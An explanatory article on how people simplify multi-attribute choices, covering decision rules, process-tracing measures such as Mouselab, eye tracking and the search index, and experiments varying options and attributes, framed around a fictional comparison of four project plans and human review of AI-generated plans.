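# How people simplify choices as options and attributes multiply, and what this means for reviewing AI-generated plans

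## What does it mean to weigh options fully, and what do people do instead?

Multi-attribute choice is choice among options that differ in several respects, such as apartments that differ in rent, size and distance from work. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied it since the 1950s. Much of their work compares the procedure theorists usually recommend, which uses all the information about every option, with the shorter procedures people seem to follow when there is a lot of information.

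The information fits in a table with a row for each option and a column for each attribute, a property on which the chooser compares the options. Suppose a manager has to pick one of four plans for a project. Each plan has a score from 0 to 10 on five attributes, and higher is always better, so a 9 on cost means a cheap plan. One of the attributes is reversibility, which is how easily the manager could undo the plan later. The manager has also given each attribute a weight, its share of the total importance.

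| Plan | Effectiveness (.30) | Cost (.25) | Safety margin (.20) | Reversibility (.15) | Speed (.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

The scores are fictional, and they make different procedures end in different plans. With many other tables the procedures would agree.

Someone who receives several plans from AI systems, with a comparison of their costs and risks, is looking at a table like this one. Some proposals for keeping AI systems under human control depend on that person choosing well. If the person decides by effectiveness and cost alone, nobody has weighed reversibility, even though a human approved the plan.

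### Trading good points against bad

The usual recommendation is the weighted additive rule. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, wrote out this rule and nine others as step-by-step procedures for a computer. The chooser takes one option, multiplies its score on each attribute by that attribute's weight, and adds up the products. Then the chooser does the same for every other option and takes the highest total. For plan D the sum is

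.30 × 5 + .25 × 9 + .20 × 9 + .15 × 9 + .10 × 7 = 7.60

Plan B scores 7.25, C scores 6.05 and A scores 5.10, so the manager chooses D. Weighing the options fully means using all twenty scores and all five weights to reach that choice.

D wins even though it has the lowest effectiveness score in the table and effectiveness has the largest weight. It scores two points below B on effectiveness, which lowers its weighted total by .60 relative to B's. But it leads B by two points on cost and by one point on each of the other three attributes, which together add .95. A strategy is compensatory when a good value on one attribute can make up for a bad value on another in this way. The equal-weight rule is also compensatory, but it is simpler because it leaves out the weights. The manager adds up each plan's scores, which gives 39 for D, 36 for B, 30 for C and 23 for A, and chooses D again.

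The weighted total requires a weight for each attribute and assumes that points on one attribute can be traded for points on another at a fixed rate. Someone who believes that no gain in speed could excuse a thin safety margin doesn't accept that trade, and for them a firm minimum on safety is a considered judgment, not a shortcut. So D is the best plan and A the worst by this standard, for a manager who has these weights.

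### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, doubted that people weigh options fully. Economic theory at the time assumed that a chooser could attach a value to every possible outcome and rank them all consistently. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity, and proposed treating the limits of the chooser's computing ability as constraints on rational choice, just like limits in the outside world. He acknowledged that his proposal rested on everyday observation, since the experimental evidence didn't yet exist. According to Competition Policy International, the name "bounded rationality" first appeared in 1957, in Simon's book *Models of Man*.

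People can replace full weighing with a simpler procedure that has three parts. First, they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of grading them finely. A person selling a house might set $15,000 as an acceptable price and treat any offer above it as good enough. Second, when values can't be measured on a common scale, they set a minimum for each. A person choosing a job might set minimums for salary, climate and prestige, and call a job satisfactory only if it meets all three. Third, they look at options one after another and take the first satisfactory one. This can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to examine. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, where sixteen further moves allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and needed to examine fewer than 100.

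Under the conjunctive rule, the chooser sets a cutoff, the lowest acceptable value, for each attribute examined and keeps only the options that meet every cutoff. A chooser who satisfices applies the same test but stops at the first option that passes. If the manager's cutoff is 6 on every attribute, Plan A fails on cost, C on safety margin, and D on effectiveness, so only B is left. A satisficing manager who reads from the top of the table stops at B without looking at C or D.

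Both rules are noncompensatory, which means that good values on other attributes cannot make up for a bad value on one. D fails because its 5 on effectiveness misses the cutoff, even though it has three scores of 9.

The result depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 5, both B and D pass. The conjunctive rule then keeps both as a consideration set, the options left for closer comparison, while a satisficer takes whichever comes first. With a cutoff of 7, no option passes. Simon expected people to lower their minimums when satisfactory options are hard to find and raise them when they are easy to find. Payne and colleagues needed a rule that a computer could execute at once, so their version of satisficing picks at random when every option fails.

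### Deciding on the most important attribute

The lexicographic rule is named after the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second only when the first is the same. The chooser takes the option with the best value on the most important attribute. If several options tie, the next most important attribute decides among them, and so on. In the example, the manager compares the plans on effectiveness and takes plan A, which scores highest at 9. The manager has read four of the twenty scores and never finds out that A scores 4 on cost, 3 on safety margin and 2 on reversibility. Plan A has the lowest weighted total of the four plans.

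One complaint is that a 9 and an 8 may not really differ. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Amos Tversky (1969) described a rule that allows for this, called the lexicographic semiorder. An employer might care far more about intelligence than about experience but know that test scores are unreliable. So the employer picks the brighter of two applicants only when their scores are more than, say, three points apart, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. This sensible-sounding rule can lead the employer to pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

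The four plans show how this can happen. Suppose the manager compares them in pairs and picks the more effective plan, unless the scores differ by one point or less, in which case the manager picks the cheaper one. A beats B because it scores 9 on effectiveness and B scores 7. B beats C because their scores, 7 and 8, are within one point and B is cheaper. C beats A because their scores, 8 and 9, are also within one point and C is cheaper. The manager therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the order of the comparisons decides which plan survives.

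The semiorder avoids the circle when it is applied to the whole table at once, as Payne and colleagues define it. The manager finds the best effectiveness score, treats every plan within one point of it as tied, and chooses the least expensive of those. That leaves A and C, and the manager takes C, although B would have beaten C in a direct comparison. Researchers disagree about whether real preferences run in circles. Tversky thought that some people's do, predictably, under the right conditions. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies in *Transitivity of preferences*, and argued that unambiguous evidence was still lacking.

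Take-the-best is closely related to the lexicographic rule, but it is used for questions that have a right answer, such as which of two plans will finish sooner, rather than for questions of preference. The chooser infers the answer from yes-or-no attributes, checking them one at a time and deciding by the first that differs between the options. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Robyn Dawes, whose list of strategies appears in Decision Science News' *Strategies for decision making*, point out that the chooser checks the attributes in order of validity, meaning how well each has distinguished good options from bad ones in the past, rather than in order of importance as in the lexicographic rule. Suppose that a score of 6 or more counts as a yes and that validity happens to follow the order of the columns. Plans B and C both have a yes on effectiveness and on cost. On safety margin, B has a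 yes and C has a no, so the chooser infers that B will do better and stops there.

### Elimination by aspects

In elimination by aspects, the chooser goes through the attributes one at a time and drops every option that fails the cutoff, until one remains. The version that Payne and colleagues programmed starts with the most important attribute and works down. With a cutoff of 6, the manager drops D on effectiveness, then A on cost, where C passes with exactly 6. The manager then drops C on safety margin, which leaves B. By this point the manager has read nine scores and has not looked at reversibility or speed. B is a decent result, second by weighted total, but D has the highest total and was dropped at the first step for being one point short.

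Tversky's original theory, published in 1972, differs from this in an important way, because chance enters into it. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, set it out in full. An aspect is something an option either has or lacks, such as an automatic transmission in a car. A graded attribute like cost has to become a yes-or-no test first, as Batley and Daly (2006), in *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models of choice*, note, for instance by asking whether the score reaches a cutoff. At each stage the chooser disregards aspects that all the remaining options have or that none has, since these can't narrow the field. From the rest the chooser selects one aspect, with probability proportional to its weight, and drops every option that lacks it. The process repeats until one option is left. The probability of choosing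 option x from a set S is therefore

P(x | S) = Σₖ (wₖ / W) · P(x | Sₖ)

The sum runs over the aspects k that x has and that can still eliminate an option. The weight of aspect k is wₖ, W is the total weight of all aspects that can still eliminate an option, and Sₖ is the set of options that remain after k is selected. When x is the only option left, the probability is 1.

With a cutoff of 6 the formula has little to do, because B passes on every attribute and, as Batley and Daly observe, an option with all the aspects always wins. A cutoff of 7 is more interesting:

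- Effectiveness comes up first with probability .30 and leaves A, B and C. Among these, cost, safety margin and reversibility (.60 together) would each leave only B, and speed (.10) would leave only C. So B wins six times in seven and C once.
- Cost, safety margin or reversibility comes up first with probability .60 and leaves B and D. Effectiveness (.30) then favors B and speed (.10) favors D, so B wins three times in four.
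- Speed comes up first with probability .10 and leaves C and D. Effectiveness (.30) then favors C and the other three (.60) favor D, so D wins two times in three.

Overall, the manager chooses B with probability .707, D with .217 and C with .076, and never chooses A. Plan A passes only the effectiveness test, which B and C also pass, so no later test can favor it. Under the lexicographic rule, the same plan wins every time.

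In a passage that Kohli and Jedidi quote, Tversky explained that any one choice is entirely deterministic, and that the probabilities in his model reflect different states of mind at different moments. Consistent with this explanation, Kohli and Jedidi proved that the model is equivalent to drawing a complete order of the aspects at random and then going down the list as in a lexicographic rule. If the same order, most important first, comes up every time, the model reduces to the fixed-order version.

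Which attributes go unread depends on the order in which the chooser checks them. With a cutoff of 7 and a fixed order, the manager settles on plan B after checking effectiveness and cost, and never considers reversibility. In Tversky's version, reversibility sometimes comes up early, so it eliminates at least one plan in about 23 percent of choices. Hastie and Dawes describe a third version, in which the chooser starts with the attribute that stands out most. All three are called elimination by aspects, but they make different predictions about a low-weight attribute that has been made to stand out, for example by printing it in red.

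Tversky proposed elimination by aspects to account for how people choose among similar options. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, presented it as a major new theory in a field that was moving away from the idea that each option has an overall value that determines how often people choose it. An example by the economist Gérard Debreu, which Kohli and Jedidi work through, shows the problem with that idea. Suppose a person is about equally drawn to a recording of a Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite, and the shop adds a second, equally good recording of the same symphony. If each record's chance of being chosen depended only on its own value, each would have a one-third chance, and Debussy's would fall from about one half merely because Beethoven came in two versions. Under elimination by aspects, the person still chooses mainly between Beethoven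 and Debussy, so Debussy's chance stays close to one half and the two Beethoven recordings split the rest.

### Across the rows or down the columns

The rules also differ in how the chooser moves through the table. In option-wise search, the chooser reads several attributes of one option before moving to the next, as in the weighted additive, equal-weight and conjunctive rules. In attribute-wise search, the chooser compares several options on one attribute before moving to the next, as in the lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects. Tversky thought attribute-wise comparison was more natural because the values are in the same units. For example, judging how much two applicants differ in intelligence is much easier than judging the combined value of one applicant's intelligence and emotional stability.

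Compensatory strategies don't always go with option-wise search, or noncompensatory ones with attribute-wise search. The conjunctive rule is option-wise but noncompensatory. The comparison of D with B that gave .95 against .60 went attribute by attribute but was compensatory. Tversky called this the additive difference model. With three or more attributes, it rules out circular preferences only if every difference counts in strict proportion to its size. If small differences count for less than their share, a chooser can have circular preferences even after using all the information, so such preferences don't prove that someone ignored part of the table.

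There are more strategies than these. *Identifying decision strategies* (Riedl, Brandstätter and Roithmayr, 2008) classifies 13 on nine characteristics. Strategies overlap, which makes it hard to work out how a person chose. A manager who reads down the cost column may be about to drop the expensive plans or may be adding up differences. A manager who chooses B may have used the conjunctive rule, satisficing or elimination by aspects.

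## How can researchers tell which strategy a person used?

Several rules can lead the manager to plan B, so researchers try to work out which one a person followed by recording what the person says, opens or looks at before choosing. They call this process tracing. The methods differ in what they record and how much they disturb the choice.

### Thinking aloud

Researchers can ask people to say what they are thinking while they choose. *The role of process data* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011) describes the usual precautions. Participants first practice on unrelated tasks, and the experimenter reminds them to keep talking when they go quiet but doesn't ask them to explain their thoughts. Transcripts can include cutoffs, goals and feelings, which records of eye movements don't show. In one early study of real estate decisions, transcripts showed that people gave the option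 they eventually chose more attention and praise well before they settled on it.

Talking through a decision might change how people make it. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research* tested this by comparing spoken reports with a computer's record of the information people opened. Talking affected how long people took, but not how much information they opened, the pattern in which they opened it, or the accuracy of their judgments.

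Reports that people give after choosing are more doubtful. Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008), in *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, describe a 1989 experiment in which people forgot steps they had taken and reported steps they had not taken. Reisen and colleagues think reminders can reduce the forgetting, and that researchers can catch invented steps by checking whether the reported method would lead to the choices the person made.

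### Cards, boxes and eye movements

On an information board, each cell of the table is an envelope with a card inside. The participant opens envelopes in any order, and the experimenter notes which ones and when. Mouselab puts the board on a computer screen. Each cell is a closed box that opens when the mouse pointer enters it and usually closes when the pointer leaves, so the program also records how long each look lasted. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) applied the idea to running text. Its annotators uncovered texts bit by bit with the mouse before marking the one they preferred.

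An information board spares people some of the work of choosing, because the researcher has already decided which attributes matter and laid them out in columns. In active information search, people get only a brief description of the problem and have to ask for everything else. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues report that people in these studies often never ask about probabilities, which standard gambling experiments show to everyone.

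With an eye tracker, the whole table can stay visible. A camera follows light reflected by the cornea, often more than 1,000 times a second, and software works out where the person is looking. Looking at a cell takes almost no effort, whereas in Mouselab the person has to move the pointer to it.

That small effort changes behavior. *A comparison of two process tracing methods for choice tasks* (Lohse and Johnson, 1996) compared Mouselab with an eye tracker in choices among apartments and among gambles. Results differed significantly between the two methods on ten measures, including which options people chose. People using Mouselab took longer to take in the information and searched more systematically. According to a summary by Reisen and colleagues, people using the eye tracker went back to cells more often but saw a smaller share of the table.

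Hiding the cells of a table may encourage people to use the simple rules that researchers are trying to detect. Reisen and colleagues cite an experiment by Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch in which people under time pressure switched to noncompensatory rules only when the cells were hidden. When the cells were visible, people's choices fitted the weighted additive rule, even though each choice took 1.5 seconds on average.

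Another method records how a person's hand moves toward an answer. In one study of gambles, people who chose the riskier of two gains first moved the pointer slightly toward the safer one. *Movement tracking of psychological processes* (Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) is a tutorial on such data.

### Measuring a search

Suppose the manager uses Mouselab for the earlier elimination by aspects with a cutoff of 6. The manager opens effectiveness for A, B, C and D, then cost for A, B and C, then safety margin for C and finally for B. These nine looks give four standard measures:

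- The share of cells opened is 9 out of 20, or 45 percent.
- The variation in search across options is the standard deviation of the share opened for each plan. The manager opened 40 percent of A's cells, 60 percent of B's, 60 percent of C's and 20 percent of D's, so it is about 17 percentage points.
- The time on the most important attribute is 44 percent of the total if every look lasts equally long, because four of the nine looks went to effectiveness.
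- The search index, which the psychologist John Payne introduced in 1976, compares the two kinds of transition from one cell to the next:

search index = (option-wise − attribute-wise) / (option-wise + attribute-wise)

The manager made eight transitions. Six stayed within a column, so they count as attribute-wise. One, from C's cost to C's safety margin, stayed within a row, which makes it option-wise. The move from D's effectiveness to A's cost changed both row and column, so it doesn't count toward the index. The index is therefore (1 − 6) / (1 + 6) = −.71, on a scale from −1 for purely attribute-wise search to +1 for purely option-wise search.

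Each rule predicts a different pattern of looking. The other rows below assume that the chooser starts each new row or column at its beginning, never looks at the same item twice and spends equal time on each look.

| Rule | Cells opened | Variation across options (points) | Time on effectiveness | Search index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive or equal-weight, one plan at a time | 100% | 0 | 20% | +1 |
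| Weighted additive or equal-weight, one attribute at a time | 100% | 0 | 20% | −1 |
| Conjunctive, cutoff 6 | 55% | 30 | 36% | +1 |
| Satisficing, cutoff 6 | 35% | 41 | 29% | +1 |
| Elimination by aspects, cutoff 6 | 45% | 17 | 44% | −.71 |
| Lexicographic | 20% | 0 | 100% | −1 |

Take-the-best produces the lexicographic pattern when the first attribute separates the options, and otherwise continues into the next column.

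Researchers can't identify a rule from any single measure. They often treat uneven search as a sign of a noncompensatory strategy, but someone using the lexicographic rule opens exactly one cell per plan, so their search is even. Researchers also tend to treat attribute-wise search as noncompensatory, but the second row of the table is an exception, because a chooser can keep a running total for every plan and update all the totals one attribute at a time. Reisen and colleagues point to studies in which people searched by attribute and their decisions still fitted the weighted additive rule. Keeping several totals takes more memory than finishing one plan at a time, but the chooser can still compare the plans if time runs out halfway.

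### The shape of the table

The search index has another weakness, which matters for any study of what happens as tables grow. Böckenholt and Hynan (1994), in *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy*, examined how the index behaves when people open cells at random. In a table with A options and D attributes, each cell shares its row with D − 1 other cells and its column with A − 1. If attributes outnumber options, a random move is therefore more likely to be option-wise than attribute-wise. The average index under random search works out as

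(D − A) / (D + A − 2)

The expected index for random clicking is +.14 with four plans on five attributes and −.69 with twelve plans on three attributes. The second value is almost the same as the manager's −.71, so random clicking in the larger table would look like careful elimination of plans in the smaller one. Adding options will lower the index even if nobody changes strategy.

Böckenholt and Hynan proposed a measure that subtracts what chance would produce:

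SM = √N · [(AD/N)(rₐ − r_d) − (D − A)] / √[A²(D − 1) + D²(A − 1)]

N is the total number of transitions, rₐ the number of option-wise ones and r_d the number of attribute-wise ones. Random search produces scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The manager's eight transitions give a score of −3.2, so the search was much more attribute-wise than expected by chance.

Payne and Bettman (1994) replied in *The costs and benefits of alternative measures of search behavior*. They objected that the new measure gives different values to searches of the same kind, according to Perkovic, Bown and Kaptan (2018) in *Systematicity of Search Index*. Someone who reads down the effectiveness column once makes three attribute-wise transitions and scores −3.1. Someone who goes down and up the column twice makes twelve and scores −6.2. The search index is −1 in both cases. The new measure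 can also give different kinds of search nearly the same value, as it does for the single trip down the column and the manager's mixed search.

Both sides have a point. The index describes how one-sided a search was, while the corrected measure also reflects how much evidence there is that the search wasn't random, and that evidence grows with every transition. Neither allows a simple comparison between a short search in a small table and a long one in a large table. A safer check is to simulate random searches of the same length in the same table and see how far the person's index is from the indexes of the simulated searches.

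An index near zero is also ambiguous, because it can come from aimless jumping or from an orderly mixture, such as reading down two columns to drop some plans and then across the rows of the rest. Perkovic and colleagues designed a measure to separate these cases. It adds up unbroken runs of one kind of transition, giving less weight to runs that chance would often produce, and divides the total by the length of the search. The result ranges from 0 for random search to 1 for fully systematic search. An older index by Fred van Raaij compares the first half of a search with the second, which helps when people switch strategies partway through.

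### Looking and combining

All these measures record only what people look at. A manager who opens all twenty cells may have added everything up, or may have read the whole table once and then picked the cheapest plan. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* compares two accounts of how people choose between gambles, and assumes under both that people first read every box once. After that first reading, a person who weighs everything should move mostly within each gamble, while a person who compares the gambles one feature at a time should move more often between them.

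Unopened cells are more informative than opened ones. If the manager never opens any cells in the reversibility column, the scores in it can't have affected the choice. So search data can rule out full weighing much more firmly than they can establish it.

Reisen and colleagues checked search records against people's own accounts. In their first experiment, 37 students in Lausanne each made 30 choices among four real mobile phones. The students first named the attributes they wanted to know about, an average of about 6 of the 33 available, and then opened cells on a board that showed only those. Afterwards, each student worked with an experimenter to turn their method into a procedure with exact cutoffs and weights that a computer could follow. One student's procedure was to drop every phone without text messaging and a vibrating alert, take the cheapest of the rest, and settle ties by size.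 Students earned money each time their procedure picked the phone they had chosen.

Of the 31 students with usable procedures, 30 eliminated options at some point, and 22 combined elimination with adding up. The procedures reproduced 73 percent of the choices. Random picks would have matched 25 percent, and one student's procedure matched 34 percent of the other students' choices. Versions of the weighted additive rule matched 55 to 57 percent, and versions of take-the-best matched 47 to 51 percent.

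This is good evidence that people can accurately describe at least part of how they choose. But the comparison favors the interviews because they produced each student's own cutoffs and scores, while the standard rules used only each student's ranking of the attributes. Reisen and colleagues also acknowledge that some students may have come up with a strategy only when the experimenter asked for one.

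The search records only partly matched the students' accounts. Compared with simulated random searches, 22 of the 31 students searched attribute-wise and 5 option-wise, which fits how often they described eliminating options. But in two thirds of the trials, students opened cells for phones that the procedure they described should already have eliminated. They may have wanted an overview before choosing a strategy.

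A second experiment gave 27 students both Mouselab and an eye tracker:

| Average per choice | Mouselab | Eye tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 37 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Looks, including repeats | 22 | 42 |
| Different cells seen | 59% | 63% |
| Looks that were repeats | 27% | 57% |
| Choices the described procedure reproduced | 69% | 63% |

Hiding the cells slowed the students down and reduced second looks, but they saw about as much of the table with either method, and most searched attribute-wise with both. This makes it less likely that the boxes led these students to use simple rules. The students had no time limit, so the result may not hold for people in a hurry. With either method, the students looked at about 50 percent more information than their procedures needed and missed about 18 percent of what they did need. Reisen and colleagues concluded that Mouselab was the more convenient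 tool, partly because they had to discard seven students' eye-tracking data.

### Working backward from choices and times

Researchers can also infer a strategy statistically from a series of choices. This doesn't disturb the chooser, but it works only if the rules being compared predict different choices. The four plans are a good test because the weighted additive rule picks D, the lexicographic rule picks A, and elimination by aspects with a cutoff of 6 picks B. But if all attributes are yes-or-no and their weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, each weight is larger than the sum of all later ones, so the weighted additive rule always picks the same option as the lexicographic rule. Researchers then can't tell these two rules apart from any number of choices, although a record of the person's search might distinguish them.

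A Bayesian classification starts with a probability for each candidate strategy and updates it according to how well the strategy predicts what the person did:

P(strategy | data) = P(data | strategy) · P(strategy) / P(data)

Suppose a person makes ten choices, each between two plans. Elimination by aspects and the weighted additive rule predict the same choice in six pairs and different choices in four. Assume people choose against their rule one time in five, whichever rule they use. The six pairs on which the rules agree don't help tell the rules apart. In the other four, the person chooses the plan predicted by elimination three times and the other plan once. The probability of these four choices is .8³ × .2 = .1024 under elimination and .2³ × .8 = .0064 under the weighted additive rule, a ratio of 16 to 1. If both rules seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that the person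 used elimination is now 16/17, or about 94 percent.

Researchers can add response times to the calculation in the same way. If, after accounting for the choices, the person's times are twice as probable under elimination as under full weighing, the ratio doubles to 32 to 1 and the probability of elimination rises to 97 percent. However, it is hard to know what times to expect. *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making* points out that a fast response can come from a careless look at the information or from an efficient method that the person has learned. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) combines choices, response times and how long people looked at each attribute to learn their preferences rather than to identify their strategies.

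The answer also depends on the assumed rate of slips. If people slip in two choices out of five, the same ten choices give a ratio of only 2.25 to 1, or a 69 percent probability of elimination. High rates are plausible, since the students in Reisen and colleagues' second experiment made the same choice only 73 percent of the time when the same four phones came up again. The calculation also compares only the strategies on the researcher's list. If a person eliminates some options and then adds up the scores of the rest, as most of the phone buyers said they did, the calculation may give a 94 percent probability that they used elimination by aspects because the combined strategy wasn't on the list.

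## Is it more options or more attributes that makes people simplify?

A table of plans can grow by adding plans or by adding attributes. Four plans on five attributes make twenty scores, and so do two plans on ten attributes. People would treat these two tables alike if they reacted only to the amount of information. In the 1970s, researchers began to vary the number of options and the number of attributes separately while recording how people searched. They found that more options changed the rule people followed, whereas more attributes mostly changed which attributes people read. Later experiments support the finding about options, with complications, but have put the one about attributes in doubt.

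### Apartments, gambles and loans

In 1976 John Payne had 18 people choose among apartments, varying both the number of apartments and the number of attributes. With two apartments, people searched in the way a compensatory strategy requires. With more, they seemed to use rules such as elimination by aspects or the conjunctive rule, dropping some apartments after reading little about them. Payne's later review, *Contingent Decision Behavior* (1982), reported that 17 of the 18 people changed in this way. Payne detected no change in strategy when the number of attributes varied.

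In *Risky choice*, Payne and Braunstein (1978) varied how many gambles people had to choose from, each with three possible outcomes. Most people's searches didn't fit a compensatory strategy, and the fit got worse as the number of gambles rose. But only 14 of 25 people showed the change from compensatory to noncompensatory rules, far fewer than when people chose among apartments.

One possible reason is that the parts of a gamble are hard to judge separately. Whether a one-in-ten chance is good or bad depends on the outcome, so a cutoff on probability alone makes less sense than a cutoff on rent. Payne cites an experiment by Rosen and Rosenkoetter in which people were more likely to examine one option at a time when the attributes depended on each other, as they do in gambles.

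In 1979 the marketing researcher Richard Olshavsky again found that people changed their decision rule when given more options. They kept the same rule when given more attributes, although they became more selective about which ones they used. Payne concluded that there was strong evidence that more options make people simplify, and weaker evidence that more attributes do.

The early experiments were better suited to detecting an effect of adding options than an effect of adding attributes. Someone choosing among several apartments can eliminate a few and then compare the rest. That strategy is impossible with only two apartments, because eliminating one settles the choice. Going from five attributes to ten doesn't make a new strategy possible in the same way. The conclusion that adding attributes doesn't change the rule people use also rests on a failure to detect an effect, which is weaker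 evidence than a change that appeared in 17 of 18 people.

Payne and Braunstein found some sign that as the number of gambles rose, people more often compared them one attribute at a time, though Payne considered this effect weaker than the change in decision rule. The effect is also harder to interpret, because adding options lowers the search index, which suggests more comparison by attribute, even when people search at random.

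Most of these early participants were choosing as consumers, and experts might have behaved differently. In *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior of Bank Loan Officers*, Biggs and colleagues (1985) gave eleven experienced loan officers sets of companies that wanted to borrow, and studied their decisions using information boards and by having them think aloud. As the sets grew, the officers behaved more as if they were using noncompensatory strategies. When the companies had similar profiles, the officers used more compensatory strategies, probably because a cutoff tends to pass or fail similar companies together and so doesn't help to choose between them. The experiment suggests that expertise doesn't prevent simplification, but it doesn't settle whether more options or more attributes cause it, since the task can grow through more companies, more attributes or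 both.

People can make a choice among several options manageable by comparing two at a time, without setting any cutoff. Russo and Rosen recorded eye movements while people chose among six used cars. They counted a look from one car to another and back again as a comparison of that pair, and checked this reading against what people said aloud. People spent most of the process comparing pairs, which they picked largely for convenience, and did not use the comparisons to eliminate cars in sequence. The comparisons could have been either compensatory or noncompensatory.

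Early signs also suggested that attributes mattered more than Payne had concluded. According to the psychologist Thorsten Pachur, the review *Process tracing methods* (Ford, Schmitt and colleagues, 1989) linked larger numbers of attributes to the use of noncompensatory strategies. However, several of the experiments behind this link used information boards, so people may have skipped columns only because opening the cells was a nuisance.

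### More attributes with everything in view

*Strategy selection in decisions from givens* (Pachur, 2022) studied decisions from givens, in which the chooser can see all the information at once. Many psychologists expected people to simplify very little in these decisions, because looking at another value takes almost no effort.

Pachur first reviewed 28 earlier studies in which people chose between two options on yes-or-no attributes, with every value visible. Depending on the study, researchers classified between 0 and 81 percent of people as noncompensatory. Studies with realistic material were at the high end. When airport customs officers judged passengers from profiles listing attributes such as age, luggage and flight origin, take-the-best described almost two thirds of the officers better than a compensatory rule did.

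Studies that found more noncompensatory choice tended to show more attributes and to describe each in its own words or pictures, rather than using the same symbols for all of them, such as a plus for good and a minus for bad. These two differences usually occurred together, so the review couldn't establish which one mattered.

The first experiment varied them separately. Pachur asked 80 people, mostly students in Basel, to pick the more valuable of two diamonds, 120 times each. The diamonds had either four attributes, such as size and the proportions of the cut, or eight, which also included color, clarity and the certifying laboratory. Half the people saw the same pair of symbols for every attribute, and half saw a different pair for each. Everyone practiced until they knew which symbols were good. The importance weights stayed on the screen, and people had no deadline and got no feedback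 on their choices.

A Bayesian classification then used each person's choices and response times to assign them to one of four groups: weighted additive, equal-weight, take-the-best or guessing. With four attributes, 35 of 40 people were classified as using a compensatory rule (weighted additive or equal-weight) and 5 as using take-the-best. With eight attributes, 20 were classified as using a compensatory rule and 18 as using take-the-best, while the other two seemed to be guessing. Take-the-best was most common when each of the eight attributes had its own symbols, with 12 of 20 people using it.

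A second experiment with 160 people in Berlin repeated the design with more practice, breaks between blocks of choices and a new set of eight-attribute diamonds. Execution errors in the table below are mistakes in carrying out a strategy, as estimated by the classification.

| | Exp. 1, four attributes | Exp. 1, eight attributes | Exp. 2, four attributes | Exp. 2, eight attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
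| People using take-the-best | 5 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 1 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Median time per choice | 4.5 s | 9.3 s | 4.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Execution errors, compensatory users | 8% | 19% | 8% | 29% |
| Execution errors, take-the-best users | 8% | 6% | 4% | 14% |

In both experiments the number of attributes affected people's strategies, and the symbols had no reliable effect. This contradicts the older conclusion that adding attributes doesn't change which rule people use. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. With eight attributes, nearly half the people in Basel used take-the-best, while only a tenth did in Berlin, where 63 of 80 people still used a compensatory strategy.

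Those 63 people took longer when there were more attributes. The typical user of the weighted additive rule in Berlin took 4.5 seconds with four attributes and 13.3 seconds with eight, so doubling the attributes roughly tripled the time. Users of the equal-weight rule slowed down too, from 3.2 to 7.7 seconds. Pachur suggests that people can take in about four items at a glance but have to count larger numbers. Many of the people in Berlin seem to have kept their rule and used all the attributes, but worked longer and made more mistakes. The older debate had mostly considered whether people change their rule or skip attributes.

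Some people who saw eight attributes may not have used them all. Pachur added a version of the weighted additive rule that used only the four most important attributes, and it fitted some of these people, particularly in Berlin. But their estimated error rates were about as high as those of people who seemed to use all eight, so ignoring half the attributes doesn't explain the mistakes.

In the first experiment, the choices with four and eight attributes differed in more than the number of attributes. Pachur used every possible pair of diamonds with four attributes, but with eight selected pairs on which take-the-best and the compensatory rules disagreed. Such pairs help to identify a person's rule, but the diamonds in them also scored closer together. By the weighted additive rule, the better diamond led by about .9 on average in the four-attribute pairs and by only about .3 in the eight-attribute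 pairs. This smaller gap also made it harder to add up the evidence correctly, which might explain some of the errors and why some people gave up on adding.

The pairs in the other conditions had the opposite weakness, because few of them could distinguish the weighted additive rule from take-the-best. The two rules disagreed on only 10 of the 120 pairs with four attributes, and on 18 with eight attributes in Berlin. The classification therefore had to rely on those few choices and on response times. Pachur reclassified the Basel group from choices alone and got much the same result. It seems safe to conclude that going from four attributes to eight pushes some people toward take-the-best even when they can see all the information, but not that it pushes most people there.

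### What people look at in larger tables

An eye-tracking experiment at Duke University in 2019 varied both the number of options and the number of attributes. Its 122 participants each made 120 choices among fictional candidates for US president, with no time limit. They saw two or three candidates at a time, described by five, eight or eleven attributes such as party, age, religion and position on gun control. Every participant saw all six combinations in random order.

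| Average per choice | Two candidates, five attributes | Three candidates, eleven attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Cells shown | 10 | 33 |
| Different cells seen | about 7 | about 15 |
| Share of cells seen | 71% | 45% |
| Looks, including repeats | 17 | 32 |
| Effect of supporting gun control | 52 points | 46 points |
| Effect of supporting higher taxes on the wealthy | 41 points | 46 points |
| Effect of being a Democrat | 16 points | 10 points |

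The last three rows show how much each attribute changed a candidate's chance of being chosen, in percentage points. The policy effects compare strong support with strong opposition, and the party effect compares a Democrat with a Republican.

People read more cells in the larger table but left a larger share of it unread. They saw between three and four attributes per candidate when there were five, and about five when there were eleven. Adding a third candidate lowered the share of cells seen by about ten percentage points, and adding six attributes lowered it by roughly 16. The two drops can't be compared directly because the attributes added more cells, but the results do show that people leave many of the extra attributes unread.

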